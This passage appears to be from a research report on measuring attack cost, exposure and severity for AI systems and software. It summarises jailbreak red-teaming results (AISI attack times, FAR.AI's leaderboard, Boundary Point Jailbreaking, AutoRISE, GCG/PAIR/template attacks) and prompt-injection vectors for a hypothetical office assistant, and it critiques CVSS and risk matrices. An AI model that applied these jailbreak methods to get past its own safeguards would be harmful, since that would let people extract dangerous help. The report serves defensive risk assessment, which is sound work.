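Each argument therefore fits a particular attacker. Böhme and Moore's model suits someone determined to attack this one company, such as a competitor or a former employee, who will look for the cheapest open route and move to the next one when it closes. Florêncio and Herley's argument suits a criminal who sends the same malicious email to a hundred thousand companies and never learns which of them has a vulnerable connector. Neither fits a government or a person seeking revenge, because they aren't attacking for profit. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money, and accepts that a defender cannot neglect anything if the asset is infinitely valuable or attacks are free. For attackers who don't seek profit, the chance that any attack succeeds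 is a better guide than its cost.

Jailbreaks are a further case, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon may not care which model provides them. Grossklags (2008) adds a "weakest-target" game to Varian's three, in which the attacker attacks only the least protected of several targets. If a rival's model is equally capable and easier to break, a developer that strengthens its own model may do little to stop such a person. Someone attacking the office assistant has no such choice, because only one company holds the records.

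### Hours of expert work

For real systems, evaluators have tried several ways of measuring what an attack costs, and expert time is the simplest.

AISI records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. The testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later system. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

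The time needed to break a model depends heavily on what the attacker wants and which developer made the model. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across developers, the latest models took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours. A single time for a model can therefore hide a thirtyfold gap between topics. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric".

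More recent jailbreak times are no longer than the earlier ones. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Claude Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours. The difference between six hours for hacking and the earlier seven for biology doesn't show that safeguards became weaker, because the topics differ and the testers had better tools by 2026.

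When testers fail to find an attack, the effort they spent is only a lower limit on the effort required. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red teamers had spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one defence without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. A month later, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It starts with harmful prompts so distorted that some get past the safeguards, then reduces the distortion step by step while improving the attack text. The 1,700 hours measured unsuccessful effort with earlier methods, and a new method can quickly make such a figure obsolete.

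Expert hours are also spent on discovery, so they count toward *F*, not *c*. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, anyone with the text can use it with almost no effort. Seven hours of work spread over a thousand users is about 25 seconds each. CNAS therefore proposes that governments assess both how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak and how dangerous its results are.

### Prices in dollars

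*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimates discovery costs in money. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, fake authority and text encodings. They combined these into 1,000 attacks at random and another 500 with expert guidance, then ran all of them against four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

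| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

This is close to *c/p*, where *c* is the cost of testing one candidate attack and *p* is the share of candidates that are universal. Timm and colleagues also correct for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another. Expertise greatly raises *p*. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones, so a skilled attacker would need one or two tries instead of sixteen.

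An attacker using this toolkit would probably have to spend at least $14,000 on the two stronger models. That figure does not cover attackers with other tools, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses. AISI's testers had broken Fable 5 within hours a few weeks earlier, though Anthropic may have improved its safeguards in between. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. It makes the weakest-target argument too, that attackers will turn to the weakest model. For someone who would accept help from any of the four, the relevant figure is $58.

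Bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, come closer to a market price. AI developers offer them for jailbreaks, but prices for ordinary software flaws are easier to compare. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on 25 real software systems, uses 40 bounties worth $10 to $30,485. If researchers regularly claim a bounty, that suggests finding such a flaw costs them less than the reward. If nobody claims it, finding the flaw may cost more than the reward, at least for people willing to report what they find. But companies also pay more for flaws that could do more harm, so a high bounty doesn't prove that a flaw was hard to find.

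A criminal's gain matters as much as the cost, and a few tests measure it directly. Anthropic scores AI agents by the dollar value of the funds they steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Evaluators of an office assistant could similarly estimate how much a criminal could sell its records for.

### Computing effort

Researchers can also count the computation that an attack uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate in a test with ten attempts. The paper borrows the idea of a work factor from cryptography, where it means the amount of computation needed to break a code.

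A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. Computation is counted in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and includes those performed by the target model, the judge and any attacking model. The curve is a measured version of the budget curve 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c), with computation in place of dollars, and doesn't assume that all requests are equally hard. Two summaries of the curve are the computation at which the success rate reaches 50% and the curve's average height, called average efficiency, which shows how much success an attacker gets with limited computation.

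The study covered ten small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and three attacks. GCG, the search for adversarial strings described earlier, tests 128 candidate strings at every step. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The template attack picks at random from eight standard disguises. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they performed as follows on a benchmark of 200 harmful requests:

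| Attack | Success rate after ten steps | Computation to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97% | 39 TFLOPs |
| Templates | 94% | 23 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 73% | 400 TFLOPs |

PAIR has the highest success rate, but templates are the cheapest way to reach 50%. The most successful of the office assistant's vectors wasn't the most cost-effective either.

Increasing model size from half a billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the cost of reaching a 50% success rate by 20 for GCG, the expensive attack, but by less than 3 for templates, the cheap one. An attacker free to choose would use templates, so the larger model gives much less protection than the GCG result suggests.

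More training did not always make models harder to break either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The version trained on example conversations was the hardest to break. After two further stages, templates succeeded 90% of the time, up from 50%, and the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate had halved. A version of Qwen3 with special safety training was harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. For that version, the computation needed for an attack varied about fivefold between types of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most.

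GCG strings developed on a very small model worked 15% of the time on a larger one from the same family. The success rate then levelled off, so more effort on the small model would not have helped. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c) would have predicted a steady rise towards 100%.

Computation is a good common unit for comparing automated attacks, but a poor estimate of their total cost. GCG took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, each request cost at most five cents. If an attacker spends an afternoon setting up the program, that time is worth far more than the electricity. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test attacks tailored to a model's defences, and they counted every success equally, however harmful the answer was.

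### How automation dates these estimates

Automation lets an attacker pay once to develop attacks instead of working on each target separately. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an AI agent that develops its own jailbreak strategies. Its two development runs took about 15 hours and cost $116 in total, mostly for judging the results. Testing the finished attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. An attacker targeting 100 models would therefore pay about $2 to $4 per model.

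Software attacks are becoming cheaper in the same way. Forkast reports that the security company Quantro Security had AI agents write working demonstrations of how to exploit known flaws, at a median computing cost of $2.83. This work used to take a specialist a lot of time. Quantro ran its agents in a controlled research setting, so the figure excludes the cost of finding a vulnerable company and avoiding detection.

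This weakens the older argument that laborious attacks rarely pay. Florêncio and Herley's criminal could not profitably learn a million dogs' names because a person had to look up each one. A language model can search social media and write a personal email for a few cents, so many attacks that once needed work on each victim may now be scalable. Herley's test still applies, but the costs are much lower than when he wrote, so a defender who ignored an attack in 2014 because it didn't pay should recalculate.

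An estimate of attack cost therefore needs to include its date, the attacker's skill, the tools used and the type of harm sought. It also helps to work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. The cost of a connector attempt would have to fall from $2,000 to $20 before a successful attack through the connector cost no more than one through a web page. If a reusable tool lowered the cost that far, almost anyone could afford to try the attack with the highest success rate, and one success exposes 100,000 records.

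## Counting how often attacks come and what they do

To estimate how much it will lose to attacks, the company needs two quantities that success rates and attack costs don't provide. Exposure is how often the deployed assistant meets hostile input on a given vector, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does. Expected harm is the sum, over all vectors, of

exposure × success rate × severity

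Exposure has a time frame, so the result is a loss per month or year. Severity has to be an amount, such as records or dollars, because multiplying by a score from 1 to 10 gives a number with no clear meaning.

### Leaks and records

The office assistant receives 2,000 hostile emails a month, and 0.5% of them result in a successful injection, which gives 10 injections a month. Half of these leak one record each, so attacks through email leak 5 records a month.

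| Vector | Hostile items per month | Successful injections | Leaks | Records per leak | Expected records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Web page | 200 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared document | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Third-party connector | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 100,000 | 400 |
| Total | | 14.2 | 7.1 | | 407 |

Attacks through the connector have the highest success rate but cause the fewest leaks, under one in a thousand. Those leaks account for 98% of the expected loss of records.

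Severity also changes which fix looks best. In the attack tree, which treated all leaks alike, an allow-list for outgoing data helped more than removing the connector. But the allow-list cuts the expected loss from 407 records a month to 41, while removing the connector cuts it to 7.

The multiplication is valid only if the success rate applies to the attacks that arrive. The testers were skilled, but many of the 2,000 hostile emails would probably be crude copies of known attacks. If only one in ten were as good as the testers' attacks and the rest never worked, email would cause 0.5 leaks a month instead of 5.

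### Steady losses and rare disasters

An expected loss of 407 records a month comes to about 4,900 a year, but hardly any year would have a loss close to that figure. Email, web pages and shared documents together account for about 85 lost records in a typical year. The connector accounts for none in most years and 100,000 in a bad one.

If leaks happen independently at an average rate of λ per month, the chance of at least one in *t* months is

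1 − e^(−λt)

For the connector, λ is 0.004, so the chance of at least one large loss in a year is 1 − e^(−0.048), or 4.7%. Over ten years it is 38%.

Another company's assistant might lose 407 records every month through email alone. The two assistants have the same expected loss. However, the second company can plan for a few hundred complaints a month, while losing 100,000 records at once could put the first out of business. A risk estimate should therefore include both the expected loss and the chance of a loss above a stated size. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim for estimates of the second kind, such as the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

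The company can't easily check the 4.7% against its own history, because even if connector leaks were ten times as frequent, 62% of years would pass without one.

### Where exposure figures come from

A company can estimate exposure from its traffic logs by running a detector over past emails, documents and web pages. The detector makes the same two kinds of error as a judge. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 500,000 emails a month are hostile, and the detector catches 90% of those but flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 4,290 alarms, more than twice the true number of attacks. The correction for judge error works here too if the company has measured the detector's error rates, though those rates may not hold for new kinds of attack.

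The company knows least about the attack rate on the connector, the vector that accounts for most of its expected loss, because attacks there are too rare to give a precise estimate. If it has seen one hostile connector item in ten months, its best estimate is 0.1 a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025 to 0.56. The expected loss through the connector could then be anywhere from 10 to 2,200 records a month. By contrast, a single month with 2,000 hostile emails is enough to estimate the email rate to within about 4%.

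The company can avoid sorting hostile traffic from normal traffic by setting up a decoy assistant with invented records and no real users. Almost anything sent to it is suspicious. A decoy is good at attracting attacks that criminals send to everyone, but it attracts few attackers who want one company's records, and they are the most likely to spend $2,000 on a connector attack.

Incident reports cover many companies, which should help with rare events. But Murray and colleagues found reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and old incidents may reveal little about how a new model behaves.

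Ordinary cybercrime has a much longer record, and even there the data are poor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, list several reasons. Attackers rarely publicise their failures. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and they may keep quiet about those to protect their reputations.

Sources also differ in what they count as an attack. One widely quoted count puts ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. If about 3,000 criminals were responsible, as Murray and colleagues estimate, each would have made about 160,000 attempts a year and succeeded only a handful of times. They suspect that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan. They estimate about 20 attempts per criminal per year when they count only attempts to break into a particular vulnerable system. Either figure can be used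 to calculate expected harm, but only with a success rate for the same kind of attempt. Multiplying a count of emails by a success rate for break-ins would overstate the loss by a factor of thousands.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

High exposure can also produce regular failures even when the failure rate is negligible. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of catching it, but the model will misbehave about ten times in a deployment with a million queries.

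Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a small test. A query that a model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even when they have seen only refusals, for example by calculating the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence.

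The forecast depends on the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where *C* and *k* are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger *n*.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in *n* shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−1.78), or one in 60, although the highest in the test was about one in 10,000.

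To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of sample sizes and models. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

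The average error across these tests was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, though many of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method also estimates the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Estimates of it from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

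These results support order-of-magnitude estimates under fairly favourable conditions. The deployment queries came from the same source as the test queries, and nobody adjusted them in response to the model's refusals. The deployments in the study were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day.

The company doesn't need this method for the office assistant's email vector. Its testers have measured a 0.5% average success rate, and multiplying that by exposure gives the expected number of successes at any scale. The method is more useful for a developer whose tests found no failures and who wants to know whether that will last after release.

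### Building an estimate from attackers, attempts, steps and damage

When nobody can count attacks directly, analysts can estimate what the count depends on. The methodology of Murray and colleagues splits exposure into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. Risk is then

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts first choose scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. They estimate the four factors for a world without AI, then ask experts how AI with a given level of skill would change them. The experts judge that skill from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. To estimate the chance of success, the analysts break the attack into required and alternative steps, as in an attack tree, and estimate how likely each step is to succeed, assuming the previous one did.

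Murray and colleagues applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees, by criminal groups of about ten people who both steal and encrypt the victim's data. The estimate without AI has four parts:

- **Attackers: 10 groups.** They started from about 700 criminal affiliates, of which 200 were groups of the right size. They estimated that 80 of these attack firms of this size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and 10 of the 32 get in through software flaws.
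- **Attempts: 200 per group per year.** Staff time suggested 150 attempts, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income a group needs suggested 400.
- **Chance of success: 6.4%.** Nine uncertain steps have estimated chances between 50% and 90%, and this is their product.
- **Damage: about $0.8 million.** Recovery costs $650,000 on average. Ransoms add $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000.

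Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the model's ransom payments up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million, not far from a published total of $813 million for 2024. This supports the ransom part of the estimate, but four fifths of the damage is recovery costs, which the check doesn't cover. The estimates of attempts and success are also not fully independent, because the analysts got the figure of 350 attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed 10% chance of success. Multiplying it by a chance of success largely recovers the number of known successes.

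A single product doesn't show how uncertain its factors are, so the analysts ask experts for ranges. For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of possible losses.

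In 100,000 draws, the most likely loss from ransomware using the best AI of late 2025 was $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. An AI that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks used, which is probably closer to today's models, raised the most likely loss to $196 million and the 95th percentile to $2.9 billion.

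Those figures came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security specialists. Nine human experts also assessed the ransomware scenario and expected a much larger increase in risk from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of each other on average, but they differed far more on quantities such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about quantities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, once an evaluator has measured success rates carefully, most of the remaining uncertainty may come from exposure and severity.

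The 200-fold range supports Murray and colleagues' advice against basing decisions on the exact figures. The breakdown is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. If one expects ten criminal groups and the other forty, they can look for evidence on the number of groups. In a small test of the review process, the researchers planted three false estimates among twelve, and a cybersecurity expert objected to all three.

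Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk where a few extreme losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. They also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although an attack that works well should attract more attackers.

### When attackers respond

That second gap is part of an older objection to a similar formula, which risk analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism. They multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula ignores correlations between its factors and can't show how best to divide a defence budget. More fundamentally, intelligent attackers choose what to do based on what they learn, so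 the probability of an attack isn't a fixed input like the frequency of earthquakes.

Correlation between attack volume and success rate can alone make the product of their averages wrong. Suppose hostile emails to the office assistant alternate between quiet months, with 1,000 messages and a 0.2% success rate, and busy months, with 3,000 messages and a 0.8% rate, because criminals send more when they have a technique that works. The averages are still 2,000 messages and 0.5%, which multiply to 10 successful injections a month, but the true average is 13, because quiet months have 2 and busy months have 24.

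Attackers may also respond to the risk estimate. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too hard. The attacker picks the third, so the attacks the defender ranked most likely never happen.

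Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. Under the standard analysis, the attacker chooses B because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender should spend the whole budget on B. Suppose, though, that the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker tries A. Defending only against B then leaves 180,000 expected deaths, while splitting the budget leaves 144,000. If the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly, defending against B alone would be better.

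Both papers recommend modelling the attacker's choice. In the two-level models that Cox favours, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best outcome. Böhme and Moore's repeated contest over the weakest link is this general kind of model.

The office assistant's figures allow a crude version. At the costs given earlier, attackers spend $1,240 a month on the four vectors, $1,000 of it on web pages. Suppose they put all of this money into whichever vector yields the most records per dollar after the company's fix:

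| Fix | Records lost per month if attackers don't change | Records lost per month if they respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 407 | 2,480 |
| Connector removed | 7 | 310 |
| Allow-list | 41 | 248 |

If exposure is fixed, removing the connector is clearly better. If attackers respond, the allow-list has the lower expected loss because it also protects the email vector, which they would otherwise turn to. When the defender can't tell how attackers will behave, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here is the allow-list. But the allow-list's expected loss of 248 records a month comes from a roughly 3% chance each year of losing 100,000 at once, while the 310 would be a steady stream of single records. A company that could not survive the large loss should still remove the connector.

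The model overstates how freely attackers can move money between vectors. Separate criminals don't pool their budgets, and moving $1,240 to email would mean 124,000 messages a month, which the company would notice. Cox's objection also applies to some vectors more than others. Mass emailers won't change plans just because one company improved its filters, so last month's count is a reasonable forecast of next month's. But someone prepared to spend $2,000 on a single attempt will probably study the defences first. For the connector, the company would do better to work through a few scenarios, such as a competitor who switches to email and a criminal who gives up, than to rely on the figure of 0.1 hostile items a month.

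## What went wrong with vulnerability scores

Estimating exposure, success rates and harm for every vector takes a lot of work, so the company may be tempted to score each vector out of ten instead. People who defend ordinary software have scored its flaws this way since 2005, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Critics have faulted almost every part of CVSS, and in June 2026 the US government stopped requiring its agencies to use it to decide what to patch first.

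### From eight answers to one score

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and most answers have a numerical value.

A simple example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a few bytes while claiming to have sent thousands, and the server would reply with whatever was stored next to them in its memory, sometimes including passwords.

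| Question | Answer for Heartbleed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker strike? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the harm spread to other components (Scope)? | No | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
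| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The first four numbers give exploitability and the last three give impact:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 3.60

The impact and exploitability subscores add up to 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and higher scores are "critical". If the harm did spread to other components, the analyst would use a different impact formula, which includes a fifteenth power, and multiply the total by 1.08.

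Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, replaced this formula with something closer to a lookup table. Its questions allow about 15 million combinations of answers, which FIRST sorted into 270 groups. Experts ranked the groups by severity by comparing representative combinations from each, and FIRST spread the available scores over that ranking. An analyst looks up the score for a flaw's group, then adjusts it for the flaw's position within that group. FIRST also replaced the Scope question with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems.

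Heartbleed scored 5.0 under version 2, 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0. The flaw itself never changed.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically. "High" is worse than "low" by an unspecified amount, but CVSS assigns them 0.56 and 0.22, then multiplies and adds these numbers as though they were measurements. The impact formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds, although its inputs aren't probabilities.

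The numbers assigned to labels such as "low" can decide which of two flaws ranks higher. Suppose a second flaw is as easy to exploit as Heartbleed but causes a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It scores 7.3, just below Heartbleed's 7.5. The formula counts "low" as 0.22, but the word's meaning gives no reason to prefer 0.22 to 0.25. With 0.25, the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above Heartbleed.

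The best defence of the formula is that it was fitted to expert judgment. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring et al., 2022) reports that the committee behind version 3 sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels by judgment, gave each level a range of scores, and then looked for an equation that put the flaws in the right ranges. On this account, the odd constants have no meaning of their own, and the fair test is whether the equation reproduces what the experts think.

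Mell and Spring tested the CVSS formula, which Spring had earlier criticised. They took the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue kept by NIST. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared the severity of these combinations, and a voting algorithm merged their judgments into one ordering. The researchers then adjusted the official scores as little as possible to fit this ordering. The official scores differed from the adjusted ones by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the largest difference averaged 0.52 points.

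This answers a good part of the 2018 objection, since the equation does what its designers wanted. But the experts belonged to the committee that maintains CVSS, so the test can't show whether their opinions match the damage that flaws cause. The test also suggests that a difference of a few tenths between two scores means little, and the scores of Heartbleed and the second flaw above differ by no more than that.

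### Analysts who disagree, with each other and with themselves

The NIST test started from answers already filled in. In practice, analysts have to choose the answers themselves, and they often disagree. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users. Even for some of the most common types of flaw, they gave inconsistent answers about Scope, where an attack can come from, and whether another person has to act.

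One of these was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in visitors' browsers. An easy attack that causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity scores 6.1, or medium, if the analyst thinks that the victim has to act and that the harm spreads to another component. If the analyst sees the same spread but doesn't count opening a page as an action, it scores 7.2, or high. If the analyst thinks the victim has to act but sees no spread, it scores 5.4.

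Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. The study was designed to give each person four flaws, so if the 68% counts everyone who changed at least one rating, and changes were independent, about one rating in four changed. That is still a poor record for a system meant to give the same result whoever uses it.

Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the questions than with the analysts' experience or knowledge of the CVSS documentation. Training alone may therefore not fix the problem, even though 30% of respondents had never read the documentation. The finding supports FIRST's decision to remove Scope in version 4.0. Although 85% of respondents considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful. An error of one point matters little to a team that wants to separate a 9 from a 4, but it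 can change the outcome under a rule that sets a deadline at exactly 7.0.

Disagreements between scores may now be harder to notice. NIST used to add its own severity score to flaws in the NVD, which readers could compare with the score from whoever registered the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that NIST would no longer routinely do this if the registering organisation had already supplied a score. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and NIST has given up its aim of analysing every flaw. Relying on one score saves work, but readers lose an easy way to check its reliability.

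### Severity used as risk

FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. A base score like Heartbleed's 7.5 reflects neither how many attackers use the flaw nor what the affected computer does. Analysts can adjust the score for both by answering further questions, but these are optional, and the NVD publishes only base scores.

Many organisations used the base score as a measure of risk anyway, sometimes because they had to. In 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 19-02*, which required federal agencies to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30, as rated in scans that used CVSS. A flaw scored 5.0, as Heartbleed originally was, would have had no deadline.

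In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci tested how well choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score reduces risk. They used the method that linked smoking to lung cancer to compare flaws that criminals had exploited with similar flaws that they had not. Fixing flaws with high scores reduced risk about as much as fixing flaws picked at random. Published attack code was a much better guide, and a working attack for sale on the black market was better still.

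FIRST can fairly reply that CVSS was never meant to predict attacks, but that doesn't justify the policy built on the score. An organisation with one number for each flaw and too many flaws to fix will sort by that number, regardless of FIRST's guidance.

### Risk matrices

Adding a rating for likelihood does not necessarily solve the problem. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with each cell labelled "low", "high" or similar. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes under 10%. It can also give very different risks the same label or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

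Both errors appear if the company puts the office assistant's vectors in a matrix. Suppose likelihood counts as high at one leak a month or more and low below one every ten months, and severity counts as high at 10,000 records or more and low below 100. Email is high on likelihood and low on severity, and the connector is the reverse. A symmetrical grid rates both as medium, although email loses 5 records a month on average and the connector loses 400. Another vector that leaked 150 records once a month would be high on likelihood and medium on severity, which most grids label "high". It would rank above the connector despite having less than half the expected loss.

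Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe. The office assistant's risks have this pattern. MATRA, the procedure used to rate the OpenClaw agent, also uses a table to convert likelihood and impact into a score, so its scores have the same weakness. A matrix is easier to defend when nobody has measured rates or losses, but a company that has measured them gains nothing by converting them into labels.

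### Flaws scored one at a time

Attackers often combine flaws. In August 2014 the security company TrustedSec reported that intruders had used Heartbleed to steal login details from a device at Community Health Systems, a US hospital group. They then logged in to its network and took data on about 4.5 million patients. Heartbleed's score of 5.0 covered only the leak from memory.

FIRST's user guide for CVSS describes how to score a chain of flaws as a single attack. In its example, one flaw lets an outsider run code with little effect, and another lets someone already on the machine take it over. Under version 3.1, the flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 separately. The chain scores 8.8 because it needs no prior access and ends in full control, so even the higher of the separate scores understates the danger.

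Somebody has to notice the chain, and a public database can't list every combination of flaws that might occur on every network. Two flaws form a chain only where both are present. An organisation can find its own chains by drawing an attack tree, but this requires information about its systems that a published score doesn't contain.

### Predicting exploitation

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimates daily, using features such as the flaw's age, its vendor and whether attack code is public. Unlike a CVSS score, an EPSS score is a probability, so anyone with attack data can check it. For example, if attackers exploit far fewer than a tenth of the flaws scored at 10% within 30 days, those scores were too high.

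FIRST compared two patching rules using 139,473 flaws that were public on October 1, 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them in the following 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule takes less than a twentieth of the work and still catches most of the exploited flaws. But it misses over a third of them, so an organisation that must catch them all needs a lower threshold.

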